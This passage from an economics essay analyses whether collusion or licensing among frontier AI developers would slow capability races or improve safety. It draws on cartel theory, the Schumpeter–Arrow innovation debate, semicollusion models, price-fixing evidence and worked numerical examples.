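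For frontier AI, the argument could favour either side. A complacent cartel would neglect safety, but it would also train new models more slowly, which supporters of collusion want. In the earlier example, the licensees did 1,200 units of safety work in the 12 months before a dangerous capability arrived. Suppose slack slows capabilities work by a quarter, so that the capability arrives after 16 months. If safety work also falls by a quarter, to 75 units a month, the total is still 1,200. If it falls by 40%, the total is 960, and if it falls by 10%, the total is 1,440.

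The outcome depends on which work managers neglect first, and there are reasons to expect it to be safety. Owners can follow a model's capabilities through test scores and revenue, but they may see no sign for years that the company has cut its safety testing. A manager who wants an easy life will do less where owners are least likely to notice. But such a manager also dislikes scandals and gambles, and a company with a comfortable income has less reason to take a chance on an untested model. Economic theory does not establish which tendency is stronger, so the evidence has to come from the record of other sheltered industries.

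Managers sheltered from competition may also find it easier to hide problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports an essay in which Amodei called AI companies a tier of risk and warned that so much power and money will tempt their leaders to play down dangers and conceal alarming test results. While a competitor has a commercial reason to expose such a failure, a fellow cartel member has a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal at one company could end an arrangement that profits them all.

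Outside monitors could take over the rivals' role, and Amodei proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Karpf doubts this would work without government enforcement. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who sits in the same office and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but they are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

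Karpf's objection applies to monitors that companies invite. A licensing authority could require monitors and pay them itself, though they might still hope for a job with a licensee.

### Where the cartel rent goes

The extra profit from collusion belongs to the companies' owners, and it does not by itself make safety work more profitable. Suppose another $10 million of testing would reduce a company's expected losses by $8 million. A company that cares only about profit won't pay for it, whether it earned $1 billion last year or $5 billion. Extra profit leads such a company to do more safety work only if it was previously too short of cash to pay for work that was worth doing, or if it expects such large future profits that it becomes more anxious to keep its licence.

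High profits do give a company a reason to spend money on keeping them. Economists use the term rent-seeking for spending that wins or protects a privileged position without producing anything of value. A simple illustration shows how collusion could increase it. Suppose the licensees share a rent R as long as the rules keep newcomers out. They spend x on lobbying for those rules, their opponents spend y against them, and the rules survive with probability x/(x + y). If the licensees lobby together, their best choice is

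x = √(Ry) − y.

With a rent of $10 billion and opponents who spend $100 million, licensees that decide together spend $900 million on lobbying and have a 90% chance of keeping their protection. If five licensees each decide alone how much to spend, each counts only its own fifth of the rent, so their lobbying totals about $350 million and the chance falls to 78%. Collusion therefore raises both the rent and the companies' chance of keeping their protection.

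This spending can also distort safety rules. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. It compares this to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for generic ones. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists whether AI companies needed an exemption to cooperate on safety. Most said no, although several wanted clearer guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures.

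### Motives and effects

The suspicion that talk of danger serves to build a cartel predates the current proposals. Fudzilla (2023) reported that in June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, wrote that large companies would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". According to Fortune (2023), he compared supporters of regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who called for America's ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally.

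Andreessen also thought that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, a slowdown has no benefit to offset the harm of a cartel, and the question is easy. A critic like Karpf has a harder case to make, because he accepts that the race is dangerous and has to show that collusion would fail to make it safer.

Critics revived the accusation in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier, and several questioned his motives or the industry's. Hanley and Rao allege bad faith by using the word "ruse", and Albergotti (2026) makes the point in the title *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks that capture, in which an industry takes control of its regulator, is the wrong word because the rules originated with big business. The head of the US Federal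 Trade Commission has also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Others think the motives are mixed. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that the call to slow down comes from a concern for safety, but argues that slower progress would also solve business problems. Models have improved so quickly that the leading companies now have several "overhangs", which a slowdown would give them time to reduce. Karpf also considers Amodei sincere, but observes that he is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

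Amodei answers that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (quoted in Angelo, 2026). That may be true, but a company can lose customers by calling its product dangerous and still gain from an agreement to slow down jointly, which would let it spend less on its next product.

The companies' motives don't determine what collusion would do. A cartel sincerely concerned about safety can still overcharge and grow careless, while Doctorow's argument, which is largely about greed, implies that a pact would slow the race. He thinks the companies lose money on every customer, and that because customers can switch easily, each company must train a new model as soon as a rival does. The companies could agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids that. Their customers could also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which he estimates are only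 four months behind. Fear of superintelligence, which he regards as hype, would solve both problems if it persuaded the government to grant an antitrust exemption and ban the open models.

If Doctorow is right about the companies' finances, they would welcome a slowdown because it would save them money. That supports the claim that collusion would slow the race. It weakens the claim that collusion would improve safety, because companies that slow down to cut costs have no obvious reason to spend the savings on safety work. Motives matter mainly because they help predict how companies will use the time and money that the agreement doesn't restrict.

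### Whether the rules would spare smaller companies

In an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei responded to the charge that his proposals would shut out small competitors. He said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Amodei's preferred way of pacing the frontier would hold back only the best models and let the companies behind them catch up. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise proposes compulsory testing only for models above a computing-power threshold.

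This is a good answer for the ten-person start-up, which would fall well below these thresholds. It is less reassuring for a well-funded newcomer that wants to reach the frontier, because the burden begins at about the point where the newcomer starts to threaten the leaders. Licensing would raise the barrier further, since a company that reached the threshold would need a licence as well as the money for tests.

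Amodei told Baker that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but he had written in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leading labs keep their positions relative to one another while the companies behind them catch up. In that case, the cartel rent would shrink, and the licensees would have a growing reason to lobby for limits on the followers too.

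## Schumpeter and Arrow on whether market power speeds or slows innovation

Supporters of collusion expect companies sheltered from competition to innovate more slowly, and so do opponents who warn of the quiet life. Many economists have believed the opposite, that large, profitable companies produce most new technology because they can afford to. If that holds for frontier AI, a cartel of licensees could develop dangerous models sooner. Economists have debated this since the 1940s, and the two positions are usually named after Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow.

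### Schumpeter's case for the large company

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter objected to the textbooks of his time, which treated perfect competition as the ideal. Under perfect competition, a market has many small companies, none of which can influence the price. Schumpeter argued that the most conspicuous progress had come from big business, and wrote that the trail of progress leads "precisely to the doors of the large concerns". *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) contrasts this passage with one of Arrow's.

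A large company can pay for research out of its profits. It also gains more from a given improvement because it sells more units. A technique that saves $1 a unit is worth $1 million to a company that sells a million units, and $10,000 to one that sells ten thousand. And research pays only if the inventor can charge more than cost for a while, which is impossible if imitators copy everything immediately. Schumpeter accepted that such market power wastes some resources in the present, but he thought an economy that made the best use of its resources at every moment might still do worse in the long run.

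Schumpeter expected new products to keep destroying old monopolies, a process he called creative destruction. He thought the prospect of temporary market power drew companies into this process, but he did not defend permanent monopoly. His argument therefore only partly supports a regime that protected the same five licensees indefinitely, because they would keep their market power without the threat of being displaced.

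Shapiro also thinks the point about finance matters much less now that investors will fund young companies with no profits. A 2010 survey by Wesley Cohen, which Shapiro summarises, found that research spending typically rises in proportion to a company's size, while the number of innovations rises more slowly. Larger companies also devote more of their effort to small improvements and cheaper production.

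### Arrow's case against the secure monopolist

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what the same invention is worth to a monopolist and to a newcomer. By monopoly he meant a market with barriers to entry, in which only the monopolist can invent. Under this definition, a market where newcomers are free to attack a company's temporary lead is closer to competition.

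Suppose an innovation would earn 100 for its only seller. A monopolist that already earns 60 from the old product gains only 40 by innovating, because the new product replaces the old one. A newcomer has no existing profit to lose, so it gains the full 100. If the research costs 50, only the newcomer will do it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Arrow analyzed an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. For illustration, suppose buyers take 20 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 12 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 16 and selling 4 units, for a profit of 16. Competing companies would charge 12, sell 8 units in total and make no profit.

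If an invention cuts the cost to 10, the monopolist charges 15, sells 5 units and earns 25, a gain of 9. In the competitive industry, an inventor can charge the companies a royalty of 2 a unit. The price stays at 12, and the inventor collects 16. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 2, the monopolist charges 11, sells 9 units and earns 81, a gain of 65. The inventor in the competitive industry can set a royalty that leads to the same price of 11 and collect all 81.

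| Cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Gain to an inventor in a competitive industry | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 65 | 81 | 16 | 1.2 |

Arrow proved that this pattern is general. As inventions get bigger, the difference between the two gains grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit, then stays there. The ratio of the gains keeps falling towards 1, so existing profit is a much weaker reason to neglect an enormous invention than a small improvement.

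Arrow conceded that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value because fewer rivals can copy it, though its existing profits still reduce its incentive to invent. He also conceded that, since nobody sells insurance against failed research, a large corporation can insure itself by spreading the risk across many projects.

### What changes when a newcomer threatens

Arrow's monopolist can choose not to develop an invention because nobody else will. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose an entrant will introduce the new product if the incumbent doesn't, and the old product will still be good enough to compete with it. The entrant then earns 30 and the incumbent keeps 20. Together they earn 50, half of what a single seller would, because competition lowers prices.

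The incumbent now compares 100 with the 20 it would have left if the entrant innovated first, rather than with the 60 it earns today. It therefore gains 80 by innovating first, while the entrant gains only 30. In a contest that the higher spender always wins, the incumbent can outspend the entrant and remain a monopolist. Economists call this extra motive the efficiency effect. It arises because one seller earns more than two competing sellers do together.

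*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the debate, lists the assumptions behind the result. The company that spends most must be almost certain to win the patent, and the patent must block every other way into the market. The incumbent must start with no competitors, and the winner must be unable to sell the discovery.

Salant (1982), in a *Comment* on Gilbert and Newbery, attacked the last of these. In the example, an entrant that wins the patent can profitably sell it to the incumbent, since a single seller earns 100 and two competitors together earn 50. If they split the extra 50 equally, the entrant ends up with 55 and the incumbent with 45. The incumbent would earn 100 by winning the patent itself, so the possible deal lowers its gain from winning from 80 to 55, while raising the entrant's from 30 to 55. Because the two gains are equal, the incumbent has no reason to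 outspend a rival that is better at research.

Jennifer Reinganum questioned the assumption of certainty. In her 1983 model, spending more on research makes an early discovery more likely but never guarantees it, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds. In a simplified version, let q be the chance that the entrant innovates if the incumbent does not. If the incumbent waits, its expected profit is 60(1 − q) + 20q, so its gain from innovating is 40 + 40q. If the innovation would make the old product worthless, a displaced incumbent keeps nothing, and the gain is 40 + 60q.

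| Chance that the entrant innovates | Incumbent's gain if the old product still sells | Incumbent's gain if the old product becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 100% | 80 | 100 |
| *For comparison: entrant's gain* | *30* | *100* |

In the last column, the incumbent gains less than the entrant unless the entrant is certain to succeed. This is Reinganum's result that an incumbent invests less than its challenger when an innovation completely replaces the old product. When the old product remains a close substitute, the incumbent can invest more, and Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible examples in which it invests more than twice as fast as the entrant.

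A new AI model that is only slightly better than its predecessor resembles the middle column, since customers can keep using the old one if it is cheaper. A model that could replace most human researchers would belong in the last column. In both columns the incumbent's gain rises with the threat, and licensing lowers that threat. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* describes the opposite extreme, where anyone may enter the race. If the incumbent can also commit to its research spending in advance, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent invests more than any outsider.

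The distance between competitors also affects how hard they race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* concludes that, in models where past research counts towards success and chance plays no part, a small lead can be enough to make the others give up. The leader can then proceed as if it had no rivals. If a follower may leap ahead, competition stays vigorous. This suggests that licensees who helped one another reach equal capabilities might race harder, unless they also agreed on their pace.

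### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the two positions with data. They counted the patents that British companies took out in the United States, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and compared industries with thin and fat profit margins. Innovation was highest in industries with middling margins, so plotting it against competition gives an upside-down U.

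In their model, each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Competition is fiercer the less the companies collude on price when they are level. When competition is fierce, level companies earn little, so they are eager to pull ahead, but a company that has fallen behind has little reason to catch up.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers produces the hump. A leader earns 100, a follower earns nothing, and each of two level companies earns x, which runs from 0 under fierce competition to 50 under perfect collusion. A level company gains 100 − x by pulling ahead, and a follower gains x by catching up. Suppose that each company innovates at a rate equal to its gain, and that followers also catch up by copying, at a rate of h. The leader does no research, because its profit depends only on being ahead. In the long run, the companies draw level as often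 as one of them pulls away, and the frontier advances at a rate of

2(100 − x)(x + h)/(200 − x + h).

| Profit of each company when level (x) | Pace with slow copying (h = 60) | Pace with fast copying (h = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 46 | 100 |
| 25 (partial collusion) | 54 | 90 |
| 50 (perfect collusion) | 52 | 71 |

With slow copying, colluding companies advance slightly faster than companies in fierce competition, because followers have more to gain from catching up. With fast copying, the companies are level most of the time and collusion slows them by 29%. In an earlier version of their paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2002) likewise predicted a steeper curve in industries whose companies are closer together in technology. If frontier developers copy one another within months, the last column fits them better, and it supports the claim that collusion slows the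 pace.

The table covers only collusion on price. Shapiro points out that companies allowed to discuss prices might also agree to stop spending on research. He adds that if the two companies merged, innovation in the model would stop at once, because a single owner could keep profiting from a one-step advantage indefinitely.

### How well the evidence holds up

Shapiro doubts that the inverted U is a good guide to particular markets. Each industry in the 2005 study contained many separate markets. The average profit margin was about 4%, the curve peaked at about 5%, and margins generally stayed below 10%. A cartel protected by licences might earn far more than that, and a curve fitted to margins of 0 to 10% cannot show how much firms would innovate at 40%.

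Other studies have not consistently found an inverted U. Stephen Nickell found in 1996 that productivity grew faster in companies with more competitors or lower rents, with no sign of a hump. In Lee's 2005 study of Korean manufacturing, the link between concentration and research depended on whether innovators could keep the rewards of their work. Where they could not, more concentrated industries did more research, as Schumpeter would have expected. Where they could, concentration either reduced research or produced a hump. Shapiro, who reviews both studies, says that inverted-U links between concentration and research have held up poorly once economists allow for differences in what each industry's technology makes possible.

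The effect of market power on innovation is hard to measure, partly because innovation also affects market power. A company that makes a great discovery may end up with most of the sales. A researcher who measures the market afterwards will find a near-monopoly beside a burst of innovation, and could wrongly conclude that the monopoly caused the innovation.

Studies of a single industry can deal with this better. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and switched to 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Established makers of the larger drive were slower than newcomers to offer the smaller one, and some never did.

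The delay could have had several causes. New drives took sales from old ones, which is the replacement effect. The established companies might also have found innovation more expensive. But the wish to discourage rivals should have sped them up. Igami built a model in which companies decide each year whether to enter, leave, carry on or adopt the new drive, and fitted it to records of the whole industry. In an early draft, Igami (2011) explains how he separates these motives by simulating what companies would have done if they had ignored each one in turn.

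According to the published estimate, Arrow's replacement effect explains at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers, even though the established companies had lower innovation costs and strong reasons to move first. The effect can evidently be large in a fast-moving technology, even when entry is open. In a simulation in the draft, a ban on foreign drives reduced innovation and hurt consumers. A licensing regime that kept out foreign models would resemble that ban, although its supporters might welcome the reduction in innovation.

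A second study of the hard disk industry, where mergers reduced about a dozen global makers to three between 1996 and 2015, suggests that innovation slows only when few companies remain. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2016) found that innovation rises with the number of companies and then levels off, instead of falling again, so going from ten companies to six changes little. Their simulations favoured stopping mergers once five or fewer companies remained. If AI behaved similarly, issuing five licences instead of ten would hardly affect the pace, and any slowdown would have to come from what the licensees agreed among themselves.

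The broader evidence supports Arrow more than Schumpeter, at least on efficiency. Bloom and Van Reenen surveyed managers at more than 700 medium-sized companies and found bad management more common where competition was weak. Chad Syverson found higher average productivity among concrete producers in more competitive local markets. Shapiro cites both studies in arguing that competitive pressure makes companies invest more in improving themselves. But producing concrete is very different from developing frontier AI, and most of this work concerns better use of known methods rather than the invention of new ones.

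### Shapiro's synthesis

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow were both right because they described different things. Companies innovate when a better product wins profitable sales from rivals, which he calls contestability, and Arrow's newcomer has more sales to win than the monopolist does. Companies also need to keep enough of the benefit, which he calls appropriability, so Schumpeter's innovator needs protection from instant copying. Shapiro adds that combining complementary skills can make companies better at innovation, whatever their incentives.

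He also breaks an innovator's gain into parts. Let X be the number of units a company sells without the innovation and M its profit on each. If the innovation raises profit per unit by ΔM and sales by ΔX, the company gains

XΔM + MΔX + ΔMΔX.

Suppose a licensee sells 100 units at a profit of $2 each, and a better model would let it earn $1 more per unit and win 50 more sales from rivals. Its profit would rise from $200 to $450, a gain of $250. If a price agreement had already raised the profit per unit to $4, the same improvement would raise its profit from $400 to $750. That gain of $350 is 40% larger because each sale won from a rival is worth more. If the licensees also divided up the customers, none could win extra sales, and the gain would fall to $100, which is 60% less than with no agreement.

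An agreement on research affects innovation more directly. Shapiro discusses the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. American regulators let the merger stand after a review in 2003 and 2004, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that economists had established no general link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thinks regulators know enough to presume that a merger of the only two research rivals in a field will slow innovation there, unless the companies can show otherwise.

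His reason is that part of the profit from a new product is taken from a rival. If a new model would earn 100, and 70 of that would be taken from the other party to a merger, the merged company would gain only 30. Licensees that planned their research to maximise joint profit would make the same calculation, even if they stayed separate companies.

### Reversing the sign for AI

Nearly everyone in this debate wants more innovation, whereas Miller proposes tolerating some collusion to discourage it. Arrow thought that even a competitive economy does too little research, because inventors cannot collect all the benefits they create. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007) cites the economist Massimo Motta's conclusion that monopolies and cartels do less for progress than competing companies do. Shapiro knew of nobody who had proposed tolerating some collusion to encourage innovation.

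The safety case for a cartel treats slower innovation as a benefit. If each step in capability adds to a danger that the developer doesn't pay for, companies may do too much research, and the effect Motta complains about could be a reason to favor a cartel. The view that competition drives progress supports Miller's claim that collusion would slow the race, but not his claim that it would make AI safer.

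In Arrow's view, a licensee has a reason to hold back on innovation only if it has profits that a new model would replace. A developer that loses money on its current models has no such profits. Collusion could create them by making current models a dependable source of income, but that income would have to last without further innovation. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. That competition would soon erode the profits of licensees that stopped innovating, unless the licensing regime also restrained the developers of those models.

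Less encouragingly, Arrow's replacement effect weakens as inventions get larger. A cartel already earning 60 gains only 40 from an innovation worth 100, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. From an innovation worth 1,000, the cartel gains 940, or 94% of the newcomer's gain. The replacement effect would therefore delay modest improvements the most, and would hardly restrain a push for AI that could take over much of the economy. It might still slow that push if developers could reach such a system only through many smaller steps, each of which had to pay for itself.

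On Schumpeter's view, cartel profits would finance larger training runs. Rivals spread the available money over several projects, and low margins may make investors reluctant to fund any of them. A cartel could remove both limits. But however rich the licensees are, they will not want a training run that costs 50 and adds only 40 to their joint profit. Cartel profits therefore speed up AI development when companies want larger runs but lack the cash or investors to pay for them, and add less speed when developers can raise money easily.

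### Whether safety innovation follows the same rules

A new safety technique often improves a product without replacing it. If a better filter against misuse would save a company 10 in losses, it is worth 10 whether the company earns 60 from its models or 600. So there is no replacement effect, but Schumpeter's point about size still applies, because a company with more customers avoids more losses. By this reasoning, a secure cartel could slow capabilities research without slowing this kind of safety research.

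Other safety research does threaten existing profits. A safer kind of model might require a company to abandon the one it sells now, so the replacement effect applies in full. The problem is worse for research into hidden dangers. A company that earns 60 from a model risks losing it all by discovering that the model is unsafe, while a newcomer with nothing on sale has no such reason to avoid looking. By raising the company's profits, a cartel would give it more to lose from such a discovery.

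The effect of collusion also depends on who benefits from a discovery. Suppose a technique costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five licensees $10 million. None would develop it alone, but together they would save $50 million, so they should be willing to share the cost. Arrow thought companies would neglect basic research most of all, because its results mainly help other researchers. Much of the work on understanding AI models is basic research in this sense. Collusion could correct the neglect, but an agreement limited to sharing safety research would do so just as well, and Arrow himself looked to governments and other non-profit funders.

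As in Tsoy's model, a company acting alone may pay for a safety feature that only wins customers from the other licensees, but a group that maximises joint profit will not. Collusion therefore encourages safety research that helps every licensee and discourages research that would set one apart.

The studies of British patents, hard disks and management measure inventions, product launches and productivity. They don't separate safety research from other innovation, so they cannot show which of these tendencies is stronger.

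### What the licensees still compete over

A cartel is a monopolist in Arrow's sense only if its members also decide their research together. Suppose five licensees fix prices and earn 12 each, or 60 in all, and one of them can develop a model that would earn 100 and make the existing ones worthless. That licensee would gain 88, because it would lose only its own 12 and the other four would lose the remaining 48. Without price-fixing, each licensee might earn 2 from existing models, and the one that developed the new model would gain 98.

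| Arrangement among the five licensees | Gain to whoever decides on the research |
|---|---|
| Compete on price and research | 98 |
| Fix prices, decide on research separately | 88 |
| Fix prices and decide on research jointly | 40 |
| Fix prices and decide on research jointly, while an outsider is certain to innovate if they don't | 100 |

The first three rows assume that nobody else would develop the model. If each licensee expects another to develop it, the figures in the first two rows both rise to 100, because a company that waits will lose its old profit anyway. In that case, price-fixing does not slow the race.

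If the new model costs 50 to develop, only licensees that plan research jointly and face no threat from outsiders will choose not to develop it. A government that wanted a slower pace would therefore need both joint research planning and a block on entry. Blocking entry leaves nearly all of the pressure to develop the model if the licensees still compete on research, and joint planning loses its effect once an outsider is sure to build what the licensees postpone. The theory doesn't establish which of these rows a real cartel would occupy, because that depends on whether companies that collude on price also restrain their research.

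## What colluding companies restrain: prices, research or safety

Companies that collude on one thing, usually price, often keep competing on others. Economists call this semicollusion. Steen and Sørgard's survey *Semicollusion* (2009) explains that price is the usual choice because a company can see a rival's price and respond to a cut within days, whereas research spending is hard to observe and slow to change. If AI licensees colluded only on price, the race in research would continue, and it might get faster.

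### Why fixed prices can intensify research

When a cartel raises the price, each sale earns more, so its members will spend more to win sales. The German coal industry formed a legal cartel in 1919 that set total production and gave each member a quota in proportion to its capacity. Members built more capacity to get bigger quotas, and eventually the industry could produce about 25% more than it had sold at the height of the boom. Norway's three cement producers, who had fixed prices since 1927, divided their home market in a similar way and also built capacity to get larger shares. By the early 1960s they saw large benefits in a full merger.

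*Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) shows how such a contest can cost a cartel more than it gains from colluding. In the paper's first model, two companies install capacity and then sell identical products. Suppose buyers purchase 1 − p units at a price of p, each unit of capacity costs 0.1, and there are no other costs. If the companies compete on both capacity and sales, each installs 0.3 units, the price is 0.4, and each earns 0.09.

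Now suppose they know that they will later fix the price at 0.5 and divide the sales in proportion to capacity. Total revenue will be 0.25, so a company with capacity k facing a rival with capacity k′ earns

0.25k/(k + k′) − 0.1k.

If both companies choose the same capacity, the best choice is 0.625 units each. That is two and a half times the capacity they need, and each earns only 0.0625. The price is 25% higher than under competition, but profits are 31% lower. But once they have paid for the capacity, fixing the price is still more profitable than competing, so a promise not to collude would not be credible.

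The problem may be worse for AI than this example suggests. Coal mining capacity beyond what a mine needs to serve its quota of customers stands idle, but a licensee could use spare chips to train its next model. A cartel that divided customers according to computing capacity would therefore encourage its members to buy equipment they could use to race faster.

In Fershtman and Gandal's second model, companies do research to lower their costs and then sell. The cartel divides sales so that each member gains the same percentage over what it would have earned by competing. A member with lower costs would earn more under competition, so it receives a larger share. If A is the initial cost per unit and λ measures how expensive research is, each company cuts its cost by 4(1 − A)/(9λ − 4) under competition and by (1 − A)/(2λ − 1) if it expects to collude on sales. The cut is always larger with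 collusion in the cases they consider.

In the table, research and profit under full competition equal 100. The last row uses the same assumptions for companies that also decide their research jointly.

| Arrangement | Research if it is cheap (λ = 1.2) | Profit if research is cheap | Research if it is expensive (λ = 2) | Profit if research is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on sales and research | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
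| Collude on sales, compete on research | 121 | 84 | 117 | 109 |
| Collude on both | 45 | 217 | 50 | 140 |

Colluding on sales alone increases research in both cases, and when research is cheap, the extra spending exceeds the entire gain from the cartel. Supporters of collusion can take some hope from the last row, because a cartel whose members are wasting their profits on a research race has a strong reason to extend the agreement to research, if they can find a way to verify compliance.

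The result has exceptions. Steen and Sørgard describe a model by Arijit Mukherjee in which research may fail and a company that succeeds alone gains a monopoly. In this model, collusion can reduce research if success is unlikely. A lone winner would take the market with or without a cartel, so the cartel mainly makes failure more profitable. The model may fit a long-shot attempt at a radically new kind of AI better than the next version of an existing model.

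### When companies decide on research together

Agreeing on research does not always reduce it either. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two companies whose research partly benefits each other. If a company does enough research to lower its own unit cost by x and its rival does enough to lower its own by x′, the company's cost becomes

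A − x − βx′,

where β is the share of the benefit that leaks. It is near 0 if companies can keep their discoveries to themselves, and near 1 if rivals benefit almost as much as the inventor.

Suppose one company's research lowers its own unit cost by $1 and its rival's by β dollars. In this model, a company's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the rival gains in proportion to 2β from its own lower cost and loses in proportion to 1 from facing a stronger competitor. If less than half of the saving reaches the rival, the rival loses on balance, and companies that maximise joint profit do less research than they would separately. If more than half reaches it, the rival gains, and they do more.

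The table applies their formulas to a market where research is fairly expensive. In each row, 100 is the level of research when companies decide everything separately.

| Share of the benefit that leaks | Research decided jointly, sales separately | Research and sales both decided jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44 | 50 |
| 25% | 65 | 76 |
| 50% | 100 | 117 |
| 75% | 161 | 193 |

Adding an agreement on sales increases research in every row, because the companies keep more of the benefit their research creates. In a correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) confirm that full collusion reduces research only if less than about 41% of it leaks. *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion* (Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener, 2017) uses a later version of the model that follows companies over time, and similarly finds that companies that collude pursue innovations more quickly and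 are less likely to abandon a technology.

AI methods spread quickly because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their results, and rivals can study a released model. If more than half of the benefit of research leaks to rivals, licensees that planned their research together purely for profit would do more of it than if each planned alone. But d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to leak more than the development of a specific product. A new training method might reach every licensee within months, while a finished model stays with its owner unless someone steals it. Joint planning could therefore increase work on general methods and reduce spending on rival training runs, so its effect on the pace of AI development is uncertain.

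The same reasoning supports joint safety research, but it applies less well to safety measures that only add to a company's costs, because rivals have no commercial use for such measures.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also leave out two features that make Gan's labs slow down when they choose a joint pace. Their companies win no special prize for finishing first, and their research endangers nobody. Licensees that met to protect themselves from a catastrophe might restrain research that they would have expanded if they had met only to raise profits.

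### What happened in American price-fixing cases

*Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang 2025, first circulated as *How Does Price Competition Affect Innovation?*) tests these ideas on all 461 known American cartel cases outside finance from 1975 to 2016. The cases involved 1,818 companies, of which 833 had filed at least one patent. The median cartel lasted five years.

Kang compares colluding companies with companies in neighbouring markets, over the four years before and after a cartel formed and again around its collapse, which removes trends that affected the whole industry. Looking at both events also helps to rule out coincidence, because an increase with some other cause would not be expected to reverse when the cartel ended.

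| Measure | Change after a cartel formed | Change in the four years after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | +28% | −7% |
| Patents among the most cited 10% | +20% | +6% |
| Research spending (public companies) | +16% | −7% |
| Number of technology fields | +16% | −6% |
| Number of inventors | +34% | −14% |

The increases are substantial. An average colluding company filed about 13 more patents a year, and a public company spent about $76 million more a year on research. The changes after collapse are less certain, and the first four are too small to distinguish statistically from no change, but over a longer period patent filings returned to roughly their pre-cartel level. Kang expects this delay because companies do not abandon projects on the day a cartel ends.

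The effect was strongest in fast-growing industries and those with many patents, such as electronics and pharmaceuticals, which resemble AI more than cement does. Companies in strong cartels, which held a large share of their industry, increased patenting by 34% and research spending by 22%, while those in weak cartels showed no clear change.

Kang also tries to separate the effect of extra money from the effect of managers' confidence in future profits. A cartel lets competitors outside it charge higher prices too, but only its members know about the agreement. Those competitors' patent filings rose by 6%, from which Kang estimates that money accounts for at least a quarter of the effect. Managers' confidence may account for up to three quarters. AI licences would strengthen that confidence by keeping newcomers out.

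These results are evidence against the assumption that a price cartel would slow AI development, but they do not prove that collusion caused the extra research. Companies choose whether to join a cartel, and those that expect their industry to grow may be more likely both to collude and to invest. The study includes only cartels that the authorities discovered. Some of its samples are also small. When Kang divides public companies by how they financed themselves before colluding, the two groups contain ten and nine colluding companies.

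A study of the drug industry suggests the opposite. Makers of branded drugs used to pay makers of generic copies to delay launching them, until a 2013 Supreme Court ruling made such deals legally riskier. VoxEU reports that established companies that faced more competition then started more new drug trials. The study also found that easier entry for generics may have discouraged new inventors.

The two findings are compatible if the kind of collusion matters. A member of a price cartel can still take customers from the others by inventing something better, but a company that pays its rival to stay out of the market no longer has to beat that rival. Research on competition in general is also divided. Kang cites one study in which American manufacturers innovated more when they faced more foreign competition, and another in which competition from Chinese imports reduced their patents and research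 spending.

### The American smog case

Patents mostly protect inventions that companies hope to profit from, so they are weak evidence about technology that mainly protects other people. The car industry offers better evidence. In the 1960s, the American government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, which caused about 60% of the country's air pollution, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, alleging that they had instead cooperated to delay the technology. The lawsuit became known as the "smog conspiracy" case and covered conduct going back to 1953, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website.

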